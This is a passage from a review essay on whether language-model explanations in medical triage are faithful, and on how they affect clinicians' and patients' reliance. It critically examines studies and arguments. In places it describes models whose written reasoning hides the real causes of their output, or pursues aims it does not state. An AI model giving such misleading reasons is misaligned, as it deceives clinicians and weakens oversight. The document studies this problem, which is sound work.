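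One of their prompts replaced key facts with placeholders such as "[Location]", asked the model which ones it needed, and revealed only those. Regardless of the score, a fact that stays hidden can't influence the answer. A triage system could withhold the patient's ZIP code or a relative's opinion in this way. However, accuracy fell from 92% to 86% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 78% to 61% for LLaMA-70B. Deleting the ZIP code beforehand would probably reduce accuracy less, but someone has to decide in advance what is irrelevant.

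### A single score for trustworthiness

Developers who want to compare designs may prefer one number. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combine a plausibility score *P* and a faithfulness score *F*, each between 0 and 1. Their formula simplifies to the harmonic mean:

T = 2PF / (P + F)

The combined score penalises a model that does well on only one of the two measures, plausibility and faithfulness. On questions about treating pain, Google's Gemma 7B scored 0.79 for plausibility and 0.23 for faithfulness. The ordinary average would be 0.51, but its combined score was 0.36. On biomedical research questions, the same model's combined score was 0.69, so a hospital would have to measure the score on triage itself.

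The formula gives the two properties equal weight, so a system with *P* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.5 gets the same 0.64 as one with the scores reversed, although the first is more likely to mislead a nurse. Reporting the scores separately would give her more information.

The components also have problems. Half of the plausibility score measures consistency, so a model that always repeats the same nonsense would score 1 on that half. The other half relies largely on similarity to an expert's explanation. Shailya and colleagues show that raw similarity can fail badly, giving an example in which a garbled text about software scored 0.88 against an explanation of rib pain. They correct for this by checking for shared medical terms.

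One test of faithfulness rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer and rewards the model for switching. This measures whether the answer depends on the text, but in triage, a model that switched from "emergency department" to "stay at home" whenever it was given a bad argument would be dangerous. Another test removes key words and rewards the model for answering "unknown", which favoured a model that often gave that answer anyway. None of the tests checks for influences on the answer that the explanation left out.

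### Letting fixed rules set the level

Telephone triage nurses often work from written guidelines. Each one lists yes-or-no questions in order of urgency, and the first "yes" sets the level. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, automated this procedure. GPT-5.2 reads the nurse's intake note, chooses one of 314 guidelines, and answers its questions. Ordinary software then finds the first "yes" and looks up the level. If the answers are a₁ to aₙ, the level is

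L = f(a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ)

where *f* is a fixed rule that anyone with the guideline can apply by hand.

An invented guideline shows what this guarantees for the man with chest pressure:

| Question | Answer | Level if "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain for more than five minutes, with sweating? | Yes | Call an ambulance |
| Chest pain during exercise in the past day, now gone? | No | See a doctor today |
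| Pain only when pressing on the chest? | No | Care at home |

The system can truthfully explain that he needs an ambulance because he has had chest pain with sweating for more than five minutes. His wife's remark can't change the level unless it changes an answer or the choice of guideline, so the explanation is faithful about the step from the answers to the level. The labelled concepts in Steerling-8B offered less, since adjusting them worked no better than adjusting random ones.

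The guarantee doesn't cover how the language model reads the note. If the note also said that his wife suspects a pulled muscle, the model might choose a guideline for muscle injuries or wrongly answer "no" to the first question. The output wouldn't show that her remark was responsible. But a nurse could spot the wrong answer by comparing it with the note, which is far easier than working out why a model chose level 3.

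Janiszewski and colleagues tested the system on 566 written scenarios with 14 possible levels.

| Method | Correct level | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 with the chosen guideline pasted in | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |

The gap between 95% and 47% overstates the system's advantage because the guidelines' publisher wrote the scenarios. Each scenario tested one question in one guideline, and the "correct" level was whatever that guideline prescribed. The researchers acknowledge this circularity. Pasting in the guideline closed most of the gap, so the fixed rule added only about five points of accuracy. The rule's main benefit is that every level can be traced to a question.

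On two older sets of vignettes from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that many of these cases contained too little information to assign a triage level without asking a further question. ALLMTS can't ask questions, and it treats anything missing from the note as absent. If the nurse forgets to record that the man is sweating, the answer to the first question becomes "no". The system then assigns a level that is too low, and accurately explains how it reached that level.

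A system that talks to the patient can ask for missing facts. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model guide simulated patients through 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The model chose the right flowchart 84.7% of the time and handled 99.1% of replies acceptably, which included waiting when a reply was unclear. If errors were independent, the system would follow the right flowchart without a mistake in about 80% of six-question conversations. Most failures would come from starting on the wrong flowchart, and the system would then explain its advice by citing a real rule for a different complaint.

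Rules also take a lot of work to write and maintain, and they can't use a worrying sign that nobody thought to ask about. *f* may be too rigid for patients with several problems at once. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026) proposes a more flexible version for diagnosis. The language model turns a note into facts such as "troponin normal", and the software weighs them using written rules. A clinician can inspect each step, but errors in extracting the facts still affect the diagnosis.

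### Letting a scoring model set the level

An interpretable scoring model can replace the rules. Suppose a score gives three points for oxygen saturation below 92%, two for a heart rate above 100 and one for age over 65, and assigns level 2 to anyone with at least four points. A 40-year-old woman with a saturation of 90% and a heart rate of 118 gets five points. A language model can then write, "She is level 2 because her oxygen is low and her heart is beating fast." Anyone can check this reason by adding up the points. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

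Hospitals already use scoring software whose calculations are often too complicated to do by hand. Developers can apply SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and ask a language model to put the result into words. *Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (2025) describes this approach for predicting which patients will return to the emergency department. In a similar system, *NEURON* (2026), the written explanations covered factors that made up 94% of the total SHAP contribution. The explanations scored 0.79 for helping readers make sense of the prediction, compared with 0.27 for the raw SHAP values.

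The 94% measures how little the text left out, but it doesn't show whether the language model added anything. SHAP might show that a patient's age raised the predicted risk. If the language model writes that older patients often lack support at home, it has added a cause that the scoring model may have no data on. The same can happen when a language model uses friendlier words for the question that settled an ALLMTS decision. Developers can limit the harm by printing the original question, or the points, next to the paragraph.

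## How do the explanations affect what clinicians and patients do?

A nurse can use an explanation to catch a wrong triage level, but only if she reads it and acts on what she finds. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving them advice with and without reasons and comparing their decisions, which doesn't require knowing how the model reached its answer. Most of these experiments concern X-rays and skin photographs, and those with language models mostly used GPT-4 or other models of its generation.

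### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers have to measure the two separately because overall accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose a system assigns the correct triage level to 80 of 100 patients. A nurse who accepts every level gets 80 right but catches none of the system's 20 errors. A nurse who corrects 10 of those errors but wrongly changes 10 of the correct levels also gets 80 right.

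Trust questionnaires can't replace these measurements. A person who trusts a system may follow its bad advice along with its good advice, and people don't always know what has influenced them. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research that found no correlation between how useful people said an explanation was and how much it influenced them.

### Chest X-rays with written reasons

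In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge 80 chest X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. Some suggestions came without an explanation, and others came with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, a short written explanation, or both. Participants believed they were using four different models, but one classifier had produced all the suggestions.

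The format of the explanation made no significant difference to participants' average accuracy across all the X-rays. But when the model's suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. They liked the text best, and thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one that wrote explanations.

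Some of the harm came from explanations that were largely true. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a relatively correct explanation than when it came with none. ChatGPT Health gave this kind of explanation when it wrongly told the asthma patient to wait, since the patient really could speak in full sentences.

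Kayser and colleagues call the over-reliance severe, which seems too strong. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave written reasons and 63.8% when it gave none.

### Lay people and skin cancer

The effect was larger among people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs each and asked whether the mark on the skin was a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave the right answer for 10 of the 12. Some people saw only its answer and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written paragraph. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the paragraph to support the classifier's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

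The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's answers without AI.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. It comes out best overall because the AI was usually right, though the overall differences between formats were not statistically significant. If *p* is the share of answers that the AI gets right, the benefit of adding a written explanation to the bare answer is

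4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

In the formula, 4.8 is the extra gain in accuracy from written reasons when the AI is right (13.4 − 8.6), and 6.5 is the extra loss when it is wrong (21.1 − 14.6). Written reasons therefore help only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. ChatGPT Health gave the asthma patient the right triage level in only 4 of 32 answers. At that rate, if patients reacted as these participants did, they would be about five points less accurate with written reasons than with the letter alone. The formula gives the same weight to a missed emergency as to an unnecessary trip to hospital.

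GPT-4V rarely invented features of the skin. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but whether the picture showed it was a matter of judgement. When dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, participants also followed correct AI answers more readily with GPT-4V's text than with heat maps or similar images. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound especially confident.

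### Did physicians resist the errors?

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers the version of this study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 and describes trained clinicians as much more resistant to persuasion. In the clinician part of the study, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each of 12 photographs, with no list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

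When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise, but accuracy alone can't show this. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. They also scored zero on a photograph whether they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis or named a different wrong disease. To support the conclusion, the study would need to report how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

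The count of "deferential" participants has the same weakness. Participants were counted as deferential if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. This includes someone who distrusted every one of the AI's mistakes but couldn't work out the right answer. Medical students doing the same task were counted as deferential more often than the physicians, which could mean that they were more obedient or that they knew less dermatology.

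The better evidence in favour of explanations concerns calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. With written explanations, the physicians' confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of having AI at all. But when the AI was wrong, the other formats weakened the link between confidence and accuracy and the written explanations did not, so the text probably helped. Among lay people, written explanations of wrong answers weakened that link.

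A nurse who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague, so better calibration could be useful in triage even if it didn't improve her first decision.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases each. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. The step-by-step group's accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group's and 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group's.

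When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 30.6% with the short answer and 80.0% with the list of five. The researchers believe that the steps helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's errors, but the nearly equal rates for the steps and the short answer give this little support.

The accuracy of the advice also differed between the groups. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it answered briefly, and 65% when it wrote a list (counting only its first choice), so some of the advantage for radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations must have come from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically and still found a benefit from the explanations. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong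 in all three formats, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. That restriction also removed the cases in which the format had changed GPT-4's answer, and left fewer cases for detecting a difference.

Triage systems that name several possible diagnoses to appear balanced may cause the same problem as the list of five. The researchers suggest that readers stop thinking of other possibilities because a long list looks complete.

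### Trust without better decisions

One experiment did involve triage under time pressure, though for intensive care rather than on arrival at the emergency department. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 physicians in Vienna to estimate the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients, read an AI's estimate, and then revise their own. For about half the patients, the AI's estimate came with a fake graphic of the factors behind it. The graphic mixed real factors with fictional ones, and the researchers had generated all its values at random.

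They measured reliance by weight on advice, the share of the distance to the AI's estimate that a physician moved:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

A physician who starts at 60%, sees an AI estimate of 30% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of the 30 points toward the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.33. The physicians' median weight was 0.31 with the explanatory graphic and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When they later rated their trust in each system out of 10, the median was 7 for the system with the graphic and 4 for the other. They gave those ratings in 2023, at least seven months after the experiment, and some of them couldn't remember the systems. Even so, the meaningless explanation seems to have increased their trust without changing their decisions.

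Explanations can also raise acceptance. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients before surgery, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation came either alone, with SHAP scores showing how much each factor contributed, or with both the scores and a written clinical interpretation. Acceptance was highest with the interpretation. Among clinicians from emergency departments, the average weight on advice was 0.43 for the recommendation alone, 0.69 with the scores and 0.83 with the interpretation.

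The weight on advice rises whenever a clinician moves towards the AI's recommendation, even if the recommendation is wrong. These figures therefore don't show that developers should add a paragraph of clinical prose to every recommendation. Higher acceptance is an improvement only if clinicians had been rejecting good advice, and researchers would need to report correct and incorrect recommendations separately to establish that.

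### What clinicians want from a reason

Interviews help explain why clinicians may trust a reason without checking it. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, which concerns software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. They showed each clinician two cases in which the alert was correct but two explanation methods gave different main reasons for it.

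The disagreement didn't trouble most of the clinicians, because they would examine the patient anyway and cared more that the alert was accurate. This makes sense if the alert only tells a nurse whom to look at next, but less sense if a chatbot tells someone at home not to come in, because nobody will examine that patient.

Clinicians preferred explanations that agreed with their own thinking, and one doctor liked a method because "it fits with my ground truth". A plausible but false explanation could easily meet that standard. However, several participants said a plausible explanation could make them reconsider.

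Some interviewees thought that junior staff needed reasons most and that experienced staff would use them less over time. Junior staff are probably also the least able to notice a bad reason. The interviews can't show how anyone would respond to a wrong alert, because the alerts in both cases were correct.

### Members of the public choosing where to go

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for patients. In it, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom read medical scenarios and imagined that the illness was their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups each chatted with a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet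 searches.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models chose the right triage level in 56.3% of cases on average and named a relevant condition in 94.9%. People using the same models chose the right level in fewer than 44.2% of cases and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. They chose the right level about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

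Much information was lost in both directions between participants and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, but most participants didn't include one in their final answer. About 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of those that participants listed, so people were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

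Bean and colleagues didn't vary the explanations, so their study can't show what effect they had. It does show that access to whatever reasoning the chatbot offered was not enough for people to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Similarly, lay raters in the study by Afolabi and colleagues trusted the better and worse chatbot answers almost equally.

In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, a commentary on this trial and the ChatGPT Health test, the physician Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for triage. The trial supports caution, but it didn't find that chatbots made people choose a worse level of care than a search engine did. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

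### The trial that triage needs

No published trial appears to have given emergency nurses or physicians a fixed triage level and varied only the written reason for it. The Vienna experiment comes closest, but it used a graphic, collected survival estimates, and didn't distinguish good advice from bad.

In *In-Silico Sensemaking of Algorithm Aversion in an Emergency Department Digital Twin*, Son (2026) varied the type of explanation in emergency triage, but the clinicians were simulated by language models. Son presents the estimates as hypotheses to test on people. That caution is justified. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated patients, the simulated patients chose the right level more often than the real participants did, and their performance only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

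A proper trial would start with real triage notes for which a panel of experienced nurses had agreed on the level. The researchers would attach a recommended level to each note, correct for most patients, too low for some and too high for others. They would then randomly decide what the nurse sees with it:

- the level alone
- the level with a restatement of the note
- the level with a written reason of the same length

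The restatement would show whether any effect came from the reason itself or from the extra text on the screen. Some reasons for wrong triage levels should contain only true facts, since such reasons were the most harmful in the X-ray study. If the system wrongly assigned level 3 to the man with chest pressure, for example, its reason could cite his normal heart rate and oxygen saturation.

The researchers would mainly measure how often nurses kept a correct triage level and how often they corrected a wrong one, and would report missed emergencies separately. They should also record the time taken and each nurse's confidence.

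Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose nurses correct 70% of wrong triage levels when they aren't shown the system's reasons, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% when they are. They would need about 350 decisions on wrong levels in each group. If each nurse saw 25 patients, five of them with a wrong level, each group would need at least 70 nurses, and more in practice because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar.

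### Does a triage nurse have time to check?

In the X-ray study, participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per image with no explanation and 42.8 seconds with a written one. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person could read about 27 words in the extra 6.8 seconds. The step-by-step explanations that the radiologists received averaged 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read.

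A nurse who sees 15 patients an hour has four minutes for each. Just reading a 150-word explanation for each patient would take more than nine minutes of that hour. Comparing the cited facts with the note takes longer, and to catch an omission such as the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide, she has to go through the measurements herself. By then she has done most of the work of assigning a level, so the explanation has saved her little time.

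The Vienna physicians had about four minutes per patient and used about three. Laxar and colleagues suggest that time pressure left the physicians little opportunity to question the advice, which might be why the explanation had no effect. The experiment had no group without time pressure, so this remains a guess. The physicians worked faster as the session went on but didn't rely on the AI more.

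Designers could give clinicians less to read. Half of the Australian clinicians wanted reasons to be short and optional, and one of the cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggested a quick overview by default, with more detail a click away. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) discusses a more radical option for urgent care, organising the patient's information for the clinician without recommending anything. Such a triage screen might highlight a carbon dioxide level of 46 and let the nurse decide what it means.

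The nurse could also enter her own triage level before she sees the system's. In the skin study, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when physicians saw the AI's answer and written explanation before giving their own answer than when they answered first, but the order made no difference to final accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to an answer first, and that the system offer more detailed evidence when the two disagree. A nurse would then spend time on explanations only for the patients for whom a second look is most likely to matter, but she would get no warning about a patient whom she and the system had both under-triaged.

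## Is a reason that can be checked enough if it is not the real cause?

Suppose a nurse does find time to check. The system puts the man with chest pressure at level 2 and lists his arm pain, his sweating and his diabetes as the reasons. She finds all three in the note, and under her guideline, they justify level 2. She doesn't know that the system would have assigned level 3 without his wife's remark. Writers on medical AI disagree about whether this should worry her.

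### Verifying the explanation first

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model's answer, and that in critical fields it should always come with tests of its faithfulness. Their paper sets four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | How the chest-pain explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step matters to the answer | Changing "sweating" to "not sweating" makes no difference |
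| Causal dependence | The answer results from the stated reasoning | The wife's remark alone determined the level |
| Completeness | The explanation gives every critical cause | The symptoms and the remark both mattered, but the text gives only the symptoms |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets the standards of the field | It treats arm pain as a sign of a strained muscle |

An explanation can be a simplified causal model and need not describe every computation, as long as it includes the important factors and relates them correctly.

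The soundness requirement fits poorly with the others. Barez and colleagues say that all four requirements must be met, but they also accept that a model may reason badly, in which case a true account of its reasoning would be unsound. For example, "Level 2, because his wife is a nurse" would be a true account of such reasoning but would fail on soundness.

They also estimated how often researchers assume that a chain of thought reports the model's real reasoning. GPT-4o classified excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, dated April 2024 to June 2025, by how much their claims depended on that assumption. Of 35 medical papers, 14 (40%) based a method or a safety argument on it, compared with 21.7% of all the papers.

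The overall figure of 21.7% may be much too high. A person independently classified 100 of the papers and found that 10 of those GPT-4o had counted as relying on the chain made no more than a passing claim about interpretability. At 21.7%, GPT-4o would have counted only about 22 papers in a sample of that size. Barez and colleagues checked the medical papers more carefully, partly by hand, so the count of 14 is more reliable, but 35 papers is a small sample.

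Nobody can yet do all the verifying that Barez and colleagues' standard requires. Deleting findings one at a time misses redundant ones, hint tests catch only the influences that someone thinks to vary, and most hospitals can't examine a model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues themselves say that which tests to use and which guarantees to demand are open questions. A hospital that took the standard literally would have to hide the reasons from its nurses, who would lose a chance to spot a wrong triage level.

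The paper doesn't make so strong a claim, and it supports using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. A hospital could easily follow much of its advice by showing the reason without claiming that it is how the system chose the triage level.

### Using models that people can follow

Rudin's proposal in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) would remove the need for such tests. She wants hospitals and courts to use interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, instead of black boxes, which she defines as models that are too complicated to understand or that their owners keep secret.

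Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while getting their causes wrong. Suppose a triage model uses only symptoms and vital signs, and the sickest patients mostly arrive by ambulance. The rule "level 2, because he came by ambulance" might reproduce most of the model's triage levels, although the model has no information about ambulances. Rudin's own example is a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in her data, so someone could "explain" the predictions by race and match most of them.

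Rudin rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful variables. For example, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs.

Interpretable models also make it easier to add outside information. A nurse using a points score can see that pregnancy isn't on the list and raise a pregnant patient's triage level herself. If the model is a black box, she can't tell whether its output already accounts for pregnancy.

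Rudin suggests a rule that would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Under a weaker version, developers would have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. In triage, even the weaker rule would require vendors to show how much accuracy a hospital gains by choosing a chatbot over a system such as ALLMTS, in which fixed rules set the triage level.

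But triage starts with a patient's description, not a table of variables. When a man says that a belt seems to be tightening round his chest, someone has to turn this into "chest pressure: yes" before a score can use it. If the nurse does that, the system saves her little work. If a language model does it, as in ALLMTS, the system again relies on a black box, although one whose mistakes are easier to find. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns data that have already been through this step. Transparent rules don't guarantee good results either, since anyone can read the ESI and nurses who use it still often assign the wrong level.

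Her argument that explanations must be wrong also proves less than it seems to. An incomplete explanation can still be useful if it includes what the reader needs. A street map, for example, leaves out nearly everything about a city, yet drivers rely on it safely.

### Testing the results instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to explain decisions about individual patients well enough to justify trust. They recommend rigorously testing how well systems perform instead, and advise against requiring explainability for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also cautions against such a requirement. Developers could currently meet this requirement for a black box only with explanations made after the fact.

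Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium affects mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved the theory wrong. Some philosophers conclude that when causes are this poorly understood, careful testing deserves more trust than a good explanation.

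For triage, this would mean testing a system on the kinds of patients it will serve, comparing it with the nurses already doing the job, and using it only for the tasks it has been tested on and passed. The hospital would keep checking the system's results after installation.

However, a chatbot is harder to test than aspirin. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, but a vendor can replace a chatbot's model overnight. A model's performance also depends on how a case is presented. In the replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, models under-triaged emergencies far more often when they replied freely to patient-style messages.

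Good average results can also hide a consistent failure. ChatGPT Health sent every stroke patient in the test to the emergency department but under-triaged most of those with an asthma attack, so its average result is of little use to a nurse assessing an asthmatic patient.

Validation can confirm a dangerous pattern. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths better than simpler models did. A simpler model trained on the same data contained a readable rule that asthma lowered the risk of death, and the network had apparently learned the same thing. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Testing the network on more patients from those hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, because the asthmatic patients among them received the extra care too. A triage system that applied the pattern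 could send asthmatic patients home.

Defenders of validation reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. They are right, but someone has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in this case a readable model helped people notice. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that explanations help people keep control of a system in ways that validation alone can't ensure. Other philosophers add that patients' outcomes depend on how clinicians use a system as well as on its accuracy, so a slightly less accurate system that clinicians understand might do more good.

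### Judging the reason on its merits

One could also argue that the nurse in the opening case has nothing to worry about, because arm pain, sweating and diabetes in a man with chest pressure justify level 2, whatever produced the answer. Similarly, readers can check the steps of a mathematical proof without knowing how its author thought of them.

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, come close to this view, though they write about heat maps and similar methods, not the prose of language models. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw a heat map. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Clinicians can also use explanations as evidence when they justify a decision,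 especially alongside information about how the developers built and tested the system.

*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) recommends practical, incomplete explanations that help a doctor and patient decide together, combined with thorough validation in real clinics. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) claims that, in science, explanation methods can supply publicly assessable reasons for an opaque system's outputs.

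Much of this supports accepting explanations that are partly faithful, but it doesn't show that faithfulness doesn't matter. A doctor can't use an explanation to predict a model's output unless the explanation matches the model's behaviour to some extent.

Hatherley and colleagues state the stronger claim in a footnote, along with a good objection to it. Suppose a manager turns down a proposal because it threatens his position, but says there is no money. If there really is no money, he has given a good justification. But he will still refuse if money turns up, so anyone who acts on his stated reason will waste their time.

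The same thing could happen to the feverish woman whose oxygen saturation was 90%. Suppose the system cites her low oxygen as the reason for level 2 but is actually responding to her fever. A nurse gives her oxygen and her saturation rises to 97%, but the level doesn't change and the nurse can't see why. Worse, if a tablet brought down her fever first, the system might assign a less urgent level while her oxygen was still dangerously low. The stated reason was true, relevant and easy to check, but it misled the nurse about what the system would do next.

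### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published evidence that people often don't know why they did something. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that position had played a part.

Nurses, too, may give a reason for a triage level without knowing what led them to choose it. Hatherley and colleagues point out that medicine relies on experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, and they ask why AI explanations should meet a higher standard. Oh (2024), in *Position*, uses the same parallel to defend after-the-fact explanations in scientific AI, if empirical testing supports them.

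Barez and colleagues give three replies. First, people's reasoning in critical fields can be checked against direct evidence, such as official documents, while researchers often use chains of thought without such a check. Second, training can teach a model, even by accident, to pursue aims that its written reasoning doesn't mention, which doesn't normally happen with people. Third, researchers are free to inspect a model's internal activity but not a nurse's thoughts, so it's reasonable to ask more of the model.

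The first reply partly supports the opposing view, since a nurse can check an AI's stated reason against the patient's record just as she would a colleague's. The third depends on methods that still capture only a small part of what a model does. The second is stronger because it identifies a way a model's text could become less informative without anyone intending it.

Scale is another reason to treat a model's reasons differently from a nurse's. A nurse who gives too much weight to relatives' remarks affects the patients on her shifts, but a model with the same habit would repeat it in every hospital that uses it. The comparison with nurses also does not show that unfaithful reasons are harmless. Hospitals audit triage and let colleagues overrule each other partly because a confident reason from an experienced nurse may be wrong, which suggests that a model's reasons should be checked too.

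### A reason to wait is harder to check than a reason to hurry

Checking works better for some recommendations than for others. Let d₁ to dₙ be the danger signs that would each make a patient urgent. Writing ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the two kinds of recommendation need different support:

urgent: d₁ ∨ d₂ ∨ ... ∨ dₙ

safe to wait: ¬d₁ ∧ ¬d₂ ∧ ... ∧ ¬dₙ

One confirmed danger sign is enough for an "urgent" rating. If the explanation cites an oxygen saturation of 90% and the monitor shows the same reading, the nurse can accept the rating without reading the rest of the record, because nothing the explanation left out is likely to make the patient safe. A "safe to wait" rating, however, requires every danger sign to be absent. The explanation for the asthma patient truthfully cited two reassuring signs, but checking both would not have revealed the raised carbon dioxide.

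A checkable reason can be enough when a system recommends urgent care. When it recommends waiting, the nurse has to check the whole record, so the stated reason saves her little work. Wrongly telling a patient to wait is also the mistake most likely to be fatal. Developers could have the system list every danger sign in the guideline and mark each as present, absent or not recorded. The nurse could then check each entry, even if the list had no connection with how the model chose the urgency level.

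A patient at home can check even less. She can tell whether the chatbot has her symptoms right, but she usually has no guideline and can't judge whether the symptoms support the advice. For her, the system's tested accuracy matters more than the quality of its reasons. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

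### One patient or the next thousand

The answer also depends on what the explanation is for. The nurse in the opening case wants to know whether this man is level 2, and good reasons settle that. Her hospital wants to know which patients the system will get wrong next month. The same explanation is misleading for that purpose because it doesn't show that the system will assign level 3 to a man with identical symptoms who lives alone.

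Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classes it as a fixed sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the text will look for a fault in detection, although the fault lies in classification. Barez and colleagues also imagine a medical model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook reasoning. The justification helps a doctor verify that diagnosis, but it can hide systematic errors that would show up only in the real process.

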